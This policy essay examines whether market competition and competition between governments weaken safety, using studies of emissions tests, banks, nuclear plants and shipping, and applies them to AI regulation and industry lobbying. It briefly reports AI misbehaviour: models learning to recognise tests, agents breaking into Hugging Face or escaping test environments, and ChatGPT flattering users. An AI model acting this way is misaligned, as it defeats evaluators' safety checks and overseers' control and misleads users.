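In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. After adjusting for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, they found that each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by 0.09 percentage points. On average 93 per cent passed, so an extra rival meant a pass for about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

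Bennett and colleagues checked whether something else about crowded areas could explain this. Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Newly opened garages were more lenient than established ones, presumably because they needed customers. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to come back the following year, which gave garages a reason to be lenient.

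The effect was much larger in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may run testing stations in each area. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) studied what happened when the government let in another company, using more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. The pass rate at existing stations rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For the pollution test alone, it rose from 90 to about 95 per cent, so stations failed only about half as many cars for pollution. Air pollution in these areas rose by about 20 per cent.

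Traffic accidents did not increase, although stations also passed more cars on the safety test. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers learned about their bad brakes anyway and repaired them or drove more carefully. That is plausible, because bad brakes endanger the driver too.

Most of the extra leniency in Chile appeared when a monopoly gained its first rival, and further rivals added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where most drivers could already choose among many garages. They recommend giving each area to a single company.

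The same pattern would make the effect of competition on AI hard to detect. Frontier developers already have several rivals, and one more might change their behaviour very little even if the first few had changed it a great deal. A study of how developers react to a rival's surprise release could therefore find a small effect and miss most of the harm.

### Banks

American deposit insurance gives banks a reason to gamble because it repays their customers if they fail. For decades it also charged every bank the same rate, however risky its loans. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) asked why this did not cause serious trouble until the 1980s. He argued that protection from competition had made banking licences valuable, so owners had more to lose if their bank failed. As competition grew, he argued, licences lost value and banks took more risk with less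 capital. His working paper tested this on 85 large banks between 1970 and 1986. The reasoning is close to Klein and Leffler's account of why firms protect their reputations.

Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, reviewed earlier studies of competition and bank risk and called the evidence "mixed". They also described how concentration could make banks riskier. A bank with few rivals charges more for loans, and borrowers who owe more interest take bigger risks to repay it. In later work, Boyd, Jalal and De Nicoló found no trade-off between competition and stability.

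A bank can also become more careful and still be more likely to fail. In the model in *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, lower profits lead banks to make safer loans but also leave them with less money to absorb losses, and the second effect is larger. An AI developer under competitive pressure might likewise test each model more carefully and still have too little time or money in reserve when something goes wrong.

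### What separates the good results from the bad

The difference could depend on whether buyers can see the quality that matters, whether the price is fixed, whether a regulator enforces a minimum standard, and whether the firm pays for its own failures.

| Case | Effect of competition | Could buyers see the quality? | Fixed price? | Minimum standard? | Did the firm pay for failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
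| Nuclear plants | Same or better | No | No | Strong | Yes, in lost output |
| Airlines | Improvement continued | Crashes, but not maintenance | No | Strong | Partly |
| Crash protection | Better where tested | Yes, from ratings | No | Yes | Yes, in lost sales |
| Hospitals after 2006 | Fewer deaths | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, in lost patients |
| Hospitals in the 1990s | Slightly more deaths | Waiting times, but not deaths | No | Weak | Hardly |
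| Emissions tests | More false passes | Yes, but they wanted a pass | Yes | Easy to evade | Rarely |
| Banks | Studies conflict | Hardly | Deposit rates, until the 1980s | Yes | Partly |

No single condition explains why safety improved alongside competition in some of these cases but not others. English patients and New York drivers both faced a fixed price, with opposite results. A fixed price makes providers compete on whatever else customers value, which helps if customers want what the public wants. Nuclear plants did well on safety, although nobody chooses electricity by the safety of the reactor, because their owners lost money whenever a fault shut them down and the regulator could keep them shut.

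Seven cases are too few to show which condition matters most. They also differ in many other ways, so the table is better for suggesting what to look for in AI than for proving a rule.

### The four conditions applied to AI

Customers notice an AI model's everyday faults but not its catastrophic risks. Published test results and safety grades could do for AI what crash ratings did for cars, but the passenger-side results suggest that developers would improve mainly on the tests that count towards their grades. Cheating on tests, as Volkswagen did, is also a bigger problem for AI, because a model can learn to recognise a test without any engineer intending it. Researchers can also check crash ratings against deaths on the road, but they have no such check for AI ratings.

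Some of what AI customers want may also be bad for them. If the states suing OpenAI are right that ChatGPT flatters its users, that flattery is like an undeserved pass.

The price condition is the least promising for AI. Developers set their own prices, so they can spend less on safety and pass the saving on to customers. But if a government fixed prices, developers would compete harder on capability, the quality customers notice most, and this could speed up an AI race. Similarly, regulators controlled airline fares before 1978, and Rose notes that economists argued this pushed airlines to compete on service.

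Hausman warns that her result relies on a regulator strong enough to shut an unsafe plant, which she considers perhaps the most important condition. The result might disappear if the rules became less strict. The White House Accord gives nobody comparable power over a frontier developer. OpenAI's outside assessors can report what they find, but that is a much weaker power than licensing.

A regulator's quality matters as well as its powers. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later reported fewer safety events. This is a correlation, and it might mean that reviewers found more faults or that slower projects were better built. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that doubling an inspector's experience raised plant staff's emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points. AI regulators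 will be short of experienced inspectors for some time.

A regulator that cannot check the tests may not achieve much. New York audited every garage at least once in 2010 and revoked or suspended 175 licences, yet the false passes continued. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately, though they are unlikely to have become cleaner overnight. A developer that runs its own safety tests and chooses when to stop testing would be in much the same position as those garages.

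The last condition is whether a developer bears the cost of its own failures. A faulty reactor stops earning revenue at once, but OpenAI kept selling ChatGPT after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Pausing training did cost OpenAI something, but how much a pause costs depends heavily on how long the developer chooses to pause.

American nuclear law offers a partial remedy. At the time of Dubin and Rothwell's study, each plant had to have about $660 million of cover for harm outside the site, partly from ordinary insurance and partly from charges on reactor owners after an accident. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) found that higher charges would give owners more reason to install safety systems quickly.

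Applied to AI, such a scheme would make every developer pay when any one of them caused a disaster, which would give each a reason to watch the others. But it would also reduce what a careless developer paid for its own accident. If an accident cost $9 billion and three developers split it equally, the one responsible would pay only $3 billion. To avoid this, the scheme would need to charge riskier developers more, which would require someone to measure each developer's risk.

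### Failures too rare to count

These studies measure events that happen often enough to count, such as fires, heart-attack deaths and failed tests. Hausman says the most important danger, a catastrophic accident, cannot be measured directly. Suppose 50 reactors run for ten years and a disaster normally happens once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. If competition doubled that risk, the chance of at least one disaster would rise from about 5 per cent to about 10 per cent. Most likely there would be none in either case, so no statistical study could detect the difference.

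Hausman therefore has to assume that a plant with fewer small faults is also less likely to have a disaster. That is reasonable for reactors, because engineers have spent decades working out how small faults combine into large ones. Nobody has a comparable account of how an AI system would cause a catastrophe. If fewer AI agents escaped their test environments, for instance, the reason might be better isolation rather than safer models.

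The comparison also fails because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm outsiders, whereas a plane crash kills the airline's own customers and bad hospital care harms the hospital's own patients. Exhaust fumes also mostly harm outsiders, and competition did its clearest damage in emissions testing. But emissions testing is an imperfect match for AI, because a garage that passes a dirty car usually does so knowingly, while a developer that loses control of a model does not intend to.

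Finally, none of these industries rewarded being first. An airline that skimped on maintenance might sell cheaper tickets for a while, but it could not win the whole market for good. Nuclear operators competed to run existing reactors whose designs a regulator had already approved. These cases are a fair guide to AI if a lead there is worth only a few months of extra sales, but if a lead can decide the competition permanently, AI developers have a much stronger incentive to hurry than American airlines or English hospitals did.

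## Whether governments weaken their rules to compete with each other

Hausman thought that a regulator strong enough to shut an unsafe plant was perhaps the main reason competition had not made nuclear power more dangerous. But governments also compete for companies, jobs and tax revenue, and one that wants to attract AI developers may offer them weaker rules.

In the 1890s, large companies registered in New Jersey because its company law was unusually permissive. After Governor Woodrow Wilson had the law tightened in 1913, many of the largest began to move their registration to Delaware, which had copied the older version.

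Suppose two states each want to host a company that would bring 10 in taxes and jobs, and a strict safety rule would prevent 4 in harm to the host. If both keep the rule, each has an even chance of getting the company, for an expected gain of 5. If only one drops the rule, it gets the company and gains 6, and the other gains nothing. If both drop it, each has an even chance of gaining 6, for an expected gain of 3. Each state does better to drop the rule whatever the other does, so governments end up in a race to the bottom, where each has an expected gain of 3 instead of 5.

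Governments race to weaken their rules only if companies would move to escape them. A company will stay if moving costs more than complying. It also gains nothing by moving if the rule covers everything sold in a state, wherever the seller is based.

The political scientist David Vogel based the opposite theory on that last case. His book *Trading Up* (1995) described a "California effect", in which a rich market with strict rules raises standards elsewhere. Congress let California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and from 1977 let other states adopt California's limits. Carmakers could not afford to lose Californian buyers, and once they had paid to make cleaner cars, they had less reason to resist the same rule in other states. But the effect depended on federal permission. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions that cancelled the permission for California's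 latest car rules, and the state sued.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, made a similar argument about the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She thinks a jurisdiction can set rules for the world if it has a large market, the expertise to enforce strict rules and the will to adopt them. The rules must also protect something that can't move, such as consumers, and companies must find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to make a separate version for each market. The last condition often fails. When Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended its main rights to customers worldwide, but Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to contracts under American law.

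### Taxes, factories, workers and ships

The best evidence of a race to the bottom concerns company tax. *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2008) studied 21 rich countries from 1982 to 1999. When the average headline rate in the other countries fell by one percentage point, a country cut its own by about 0.7 points. Only countries that let capital move freely across their borders responded this way. That supports competition as the explanation, because governments that were merely copying other governments would have done so with or without capital controls. The average rate fell from nearly 50 per cent in the early 1980s to under 35 per cent by 2001.

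A response of 0.7 also means the race stops before it reaches the bottom. Suppose two countries respond only to each other, and one cuts its tax rate by 10 points for reasons of its own. The other cuts by 7, the first cuts another 4.9, and the cuts keep shrinking until the first country's rate is about 20 points lower and the second's about 14. Revenue held up better than rates, because many governments also removed deductions and so taxed a larger share of profits.

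Factories are harder to move than profits. *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues, 1995) reviewed more than 100 studies and found little evidence that environmental rules had driven industry abroad. It notes that compliance made up only about 2 per cent of the average American industry's total costs, and that other rich countries had similar rules.

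Later work with better data found larger effects. American law sets stricter rules for counties where air pollution exceeds federal limits, so Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, compared these counties with cleaner ones. Between 1972 and 1987, the strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of those jobs probably moved to the cleaner counties, so the country as a whole lost fewer.

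But a plant may move even if no government lowered its standards to attract it. In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, Konisky (2007) examined whether American states competed in this way when enforcing federal pollution laws. States did follow their competitors, but towards stricter enforcement as well as laxer. Federal law also set a minimum that no state could formally go below.

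In *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?*, Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) found something closer to a race among 135 countries from 1985 to 2002. When other countries weakened workers' rights to organise and bargain, a country tended to weaken its own. The pattern was stronger in countries' treatment of workers than in their laws, and strongest among countries whose standards were already low. They tried to separate competition from causes that can affect many countries at once, such as recessions and pressure from foreign lenders, but it is hard to do so completely.

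Shipping shows how a race to the bottom can be stopped. Shipowners can register a vessel in almost any country, and changing it costs little. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40 per cent of the world's shipping capacity, most of it owned elsewhere. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-registered tanker, ran aground off Brittany and spilled over 200,000 tonnes of oil. In 1982, 14 European countries agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain the dangerous ones. Ships from countries with poor records now face more inspections, so an owner who chooses a lax registry risks delays and extra expense.

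*On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) used Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001 and estimated that a ship had 63 per cent fewer faults at its next inspection. Some of that improvement might have happened without the inspection, because a ship inspected at its worst tends to look better next time. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre concluded in *Flagging Standards* (2006) that shipping had seen a race to the middle, in which the large registries raised their standards to spare their ships delays and a few smaller ones competed for the remaining owners.

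Governments have most clearly weakened their rules to compete with each other where a company could move its profits or a ship's registration on paper. The case that this happens is much weaker for environmental rules in rich countries, where moving means building a new plant and complying costs little.

### Where AI rules have weakened

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest AI law in force. Its strictest duties for "high-risk" uses were due to begin in August 2026, but in July a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will now apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit checks, and from August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and toys. The reasons stated in the law are that technical standards were late and that countries were slow to set up enforcement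 authorities.

Competition was also a concern. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in a 2024 report for the European Commission that heavy regulation was holding back Europe's technology companies, and the Commission presented the Omnibus as a way to save businesses money and encourage innovation. But the standards really were late, so the delay is weak evidence of a race to the bottom. The delay also does little for frontier developers, because the duties on makers of general-purpose models kept their original dates.

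American officials have been more open about competing. In 2025, according to Arbel and Tokson, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Vice President JD Vance warned that if the United States paused for safety, Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI on the same grounds.

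Those attempts have mostly failed so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement claiming that federal rules override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these steps is a statute.

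Some members of Congress have also tried a narrower approach. In June, a bipartisan House proposal would have overridden some state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting.

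Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the bill, is now rewriting it so that it overrides only state laws weaker than its own rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. On 22 November, governors of both parties asked Congress to leave states room to regulate how AI is used, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

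The federal government's push to stop states from regulating AI is evidence against a race to the bottom among the states, because it would be unnecessary if they were undercutting one another. It does show, however, that the national government would lower standards to compete with China.

Colorado is the closest example of a state weakening its AI rules to compete. In 2024 it passed a law on AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed it but told legislators he was concerned about its effect on the state's technology industry. The Justice Department and xAI then sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. Worry about local business and fear of losing in court could each explain the change. Like the European duties, the original law applied mostly to how businesses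 use AI rather than to the development of frontier models.

Britain fits the theory better. The government elected in 2024 planned a short law that would have made companies submit their largest models to the AI Security Institute for testing before release. In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing anonymous sources, that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration, because they feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That fear is the motive the theory predicts. The science minister later told MPs that there was "no bill at the moment", according to a blog post, *UK AI bill on ice* (2026).

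Ministers have since partly reversed course. On 19 October 2026 the government proposed adding powers over AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece in UnHerd, says these would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, a column for LBC written after MPs debated the bill in November, describes much narrower powers. The government could gather information after somebody loses control of an AI agent and an incident follows, while companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says later regulations will set out the details, so it is too early to know how strict the powers will be. They would still fall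 short of the shelved bill unless those regulations required testing before release.

### Where AI rules have tightened

Three states impose the main duties on frontier developers in the United States. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. It also requires developers to send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at about the same time, adds independent audits.

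New York has continued to regulate AI since October. It opened a registration portal for developers on 10 November, and a week later its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit. IT之家's *纽约推出 AI 监管新规，OpenAI、Anthropic 需 72 小时内上报安全事故* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul used the portal's launch to criticise technology leaders who think winning the race justifies any damage along the way.

New York's rules became more like California's by becoming weaker, except on reporting, where New York went further. Legislators removed an early requirement for outside evaluation after strong opposition, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the American think tank CSIS. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final law cut these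 to $1 million and $3 million. Governor Hochul said that the final law built on California's to create a common standard for the leading technology states.

CSIS finds the same pattern more widely. The strictest proposals failed, and the lighter ones, which resemble what leading companies already do, became law. Legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 and then removed it, so Illinois went further by keeping one. Even the free-market American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

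SB 813, another California bill, is harder to classify. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. More inspection would have made developers more careful, but the defence would have reduced what they paid for their mistakes.

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates the models has 36 people, according to Stan's earlier article, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first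 requests for information*).

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about that summer's incidents, including how many there were and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter urging European leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, bans. European officials now cite competition as a reason for stronger rules. They have warned that it leads companies to release powerful models without enough testing, and they want a global agreement.

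CSIS doubts that European and American rules are similar because of a Brussels effect, in which Europe's market forces others to adopt its rules. The computing threshold in most American bills came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and the same companies, campaigners and academics advised lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that the two places learned from each other instead.

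### Threats to leave

AI companies have warned that regulation could drive them or their staff away, but no frontier developer is known to have moved its headquarters because of an AI safety law. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said that it had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, could drive engineers out of the state. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, announced a move from California to Texas that year, but Elon Musk blamed a state law about schools and gender identity.

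| Change in the rules | Reason officials gave | What developers did |
|---|---|---|
| EU delay to high-risk duties | Late standards, slow authorities, cost to business | None known to have left |
| Federal push against US state laws | Beating China, a single national standard | Some industry groups supported it |
| Colorado's rewritten law | The governor had worried about local technology firms | xAI sued |
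| Britain's shelved bill | Staying attractive to AI companies, according to The Guardian | None known to have left |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Public safety, a common standard | OpenAI had warned about an earlier bill |
| EU powers over frontier models | Public safety | OpenAI had threatened to withdraw in 2023 |

Withholding a product costs a company less than relocating. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the British research centre GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic up to May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of them in the European Union and 7 per cent in Britain. The report tentatively attributes 56 of these 68 cases to regulation, mostly data protection law. Meta held back about 26 per cent of its releases in the European Union.

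This gives governments a reason to worry about strict rules, but GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act itself had caused delays. The companies also held back fewer releases over time and delayed no public releases in the first five months of 2026. The data stop before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, so they can't show how developers will react to fines.

### How far the older evidence applies

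Most of the older studies concern many governments competing for many companies, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. Nearly all of them are in the United States and China, and many of the American ones are based around San Francisco. A developer that left would have to persuade its researchers to follow, so moving would be more like relocating a factory than re-registering a ship. Data centres are easier to place elsewhere, and American states already compete for them with tax breaks, so the evidence on tax competition probably applies to them quite well.

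The newest laws also work like port inspections. New York's law covers models that developers build, release or run in the state, so a company based elsewhere may still have to comply, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. A developer can avoid the law only by giving up its customers there.

Safety rules may also spread more easily than privacy rules. A company can switch off a feature in Europe, but training a separate, safer model for each market would be very expensive. If Europe required developers to change how they train their models, people everywhere would probably get the changed version. This would not apply to models that a company uses only internally.

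The comparison works best when rules are cheap. Jaffe and colleagues found little relocation to avoid rules that cost about 2 per cent, and Scott Alexander's estimate for AI safety testing was 1 per cent. A rule that slowed research as much as Gan's common rule does would cost far more than any regulation in these studies. Developers would have much more reason to leave, and their governments much more reason to refuse the rule. The studies don't show whether governments would resist that pressure.

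Davies and Vadlamannati's finding about enforcement is a warning for AI too, because governments can keep a law and neglect to apply it. New York's maximum fine of $3 million is also small for these companies. Anthropic took in more than that every hour in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was about $3.75 million an hour. A fine of 3 per cent of a year's revenue at that rate would be nearly $1 billion, a much better deterrent if 36 people can build a case that stands up in court. The number of inspectors and completed investigations will therefore be a better sign of competition between governments than the text of their laws.

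The older studies of where factories locate are least useful for understanding the United States and China, which are not competing to host each other's developers. American officials who want lighter rules hope to make their own companies faster, a motive those studies don't measure. A better test would be whether those officials still wanted to override state AI laws if China accepted comparable rules in the two governments' talks about AI. If they did, the race with China would not have been their main reason.

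Countries without a leading developer face another pressure that the tax and shipping studies miss, because they depend on foreign models. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. In June 2026 the American government barred people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. It had also stopped testers outside the United States from examining new models, and Britain's AI Security Institute regained access only this autumn, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports. Smith argues that Britain should be wary of regulating companies whose models it depends on. European ports could enforce their standards because shipowners wanted to unload there and no other government stopped them, but a country that regulates AI through its market needs the developer's home government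 to let the models be sold abroad.

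## Whose interests talk of a race serves

American officials who want lighter AI rules often say that the country must beat China, and technology companies have been telling them the same thing for years. People who want stricter rules also talk about the race, but they accuse the other side of exaggerating it. The other side accuses them of exaggerating the dangers of AI. Both sides have spent heavily on politics.

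### Fewer rules and more public money

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), testified to the Senate in April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained millions of Facebook users' data. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which kinds of regulation would not help. According to VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook's biggest problems*, Zuckerberg said companies should get special consent for features such as face recognition, but that American companies had to be able to innovate in those areas, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Facebook used face recognition at the time, so he was defending one of its own products. Transformer adds that two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government.

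Defence companies used the race argument to ask for public money. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The department's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The companies gained from the increase, but the department had its own reasons to want AI, so it is hard to say how much the companies' warnings contributed.

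The story that Sam Altman cited a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" when seeking public money in 2017 is second-hand, and the view that it was a sales pitch is one official's opinion. OpenAI's 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan are firmer evidence because the company published them.

Lehane's (2025) submission for OpenAI begins with President Trump's words about America's "global dominance" in AI. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China and says OpenAI invoked it in every policy proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. The Washington Times (2025) quotes OpenAI asking for an approach that "neutralizes potential [Chinese] benefit" from burdensome state laws. In its own summary, OpenAI said it wanted to protect people's freedom to use AI from autocratic powers and from "layers of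 laws and bureaucracy".

The race is a real argument against state AI laws, because a law that delays OpenAI's next model may not delay a Chinese one. But China gains only as much time as OpenAI loses. If a law delays OpenAI by a week and the Chinese developers are seven months behind, the race gives little reason to oppose it.

Opponents of California's SB 1047 made a similar case in 2024. The bill would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but he said he objected because it regulated models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, so the veto is weak evidence that the warning about China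 worked.

The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, made the argument to the public in 2025 in Facebook and television advertisements about protecting "America's competitive edge". Its head, Doug Kelly, said a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to "surge ahead". He later claimed that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres. But Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their area, mostly because of concerns about the environment and their quality of life.

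### What the election money bought

In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, and it opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Public First, a rival network that wants stricter safeguards, followed a few months later. The table compares the two groups' records in the 2026 midterms, mostly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

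| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Dario Amodei and other safety advocates; Anthropic funds its non-election work |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| New York's 12th District | About $8 million against Alex Bores, who lost | About $15 million for Bores |

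Other counts are lower. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker that put all AI super PAC spending on House and Senate seats at $79 million. Totals can easily count the same money twice, because these networks pass money between committees before spending it. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026) reports that Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.16 million by 14 October, of which $47 million went to other committees.

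Leading the Future's 41 wins are weak evidence of its influence, since many of its candidates were in safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the vote that the two networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The most the industry spent on a competitive race was the $4.8 million that groups linked to Leading the Future put into backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

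The network's best-known success was the defeat of Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. He lost a Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination still went to a supporter of AI rules. In Florida the super PAC spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and publicly backed state AI rules that the super PAC's funders opposed.

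OpenAI's employees objected strongly to the attack on Bores, and Brockman dropped plans to give a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). At the end of June, Public First Action, the nonprofit behind Public First, said it had raised $20 million in ten days, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against this kind of spending (Axios, 2026, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). By October, Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

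However, election results may understate what Leading the Future achieved, because a legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to propose an AI bill. Blocking a law is also easier than passing one. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, noted after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

### Money for safety

Much of the record of industry lobbying comes from an article in Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, generally supports safety rules. The article's writer is a resident journalist at the Tarbell Center, which the foundation also funds. Anyone can check the quotations and the count of mentions of China, so any bias would mainly be in what the article leaves out. But the article also describes the foundation's own part in spreading the idea of a race.

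Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, backs the foundation, which was formerly called Open Philanthropy. It funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where several architects of the chip controls had worked. It also funded RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during the Biden presidency. An official who heard about the race from a RAND report, a CSET briefing and a Horizon fellow could have taken them for three independent opinions, although all three sources shared a funder.

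The foundation sells no AI, so these grants bring it influence rather than revenue. But it has close ties to companies that do sell AI. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its co-founder and former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025.

People on both sides have also moved between government and the companies. Tarun Chhabra went from CSET to the Biden White House and then to Anthropic, where he is head of national security. In the Trump administration, Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz and Michael Kratsios from Scale AI. Under either administration, such moves may mean that companies bought access, or that governments hired people who understood the technology.

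Anthropic uses the language of the race to argue for rules. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* argued that strict export controls and transparency standards were crucial to America's lead. Chhabra (2025) later presented *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* as testimony to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. That week Amodei met officials and senators to repair relations with the White House. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports that he and Trump agreed on the importance of America and its allies "winning the AI race".

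Anthropic also announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February, saying that good policy would reduce the risks and "keep America ahead in the AI race" (Anthropic, 2026). It gave another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic says the nonprofit may not use either gift to influence an election. Amodei separately gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

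The restriction on Anthropic's gifts matters less than it may seem. If a group plans to spend $30 million on public education and a donor covers $20 million of that, the group can move $20 million of its other money to elections. It could not do this if all its other donors had also given only for education, but Public First Action financed campaigns, so some of its donors must have set no such condition.

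Campaign Legal Center, which wants limits on money in politics, draws little distinction between the two camps. It counts more than $180 million from AI companies and a few rich donors, and objects that a handful of people can drown out everyone else, whichever policy they prefer. On this view, Anthropic's support for regulation is a poor defence of its spending, because the public still hears mostly from those who will profit from AI.

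### The charge of fear-mongering

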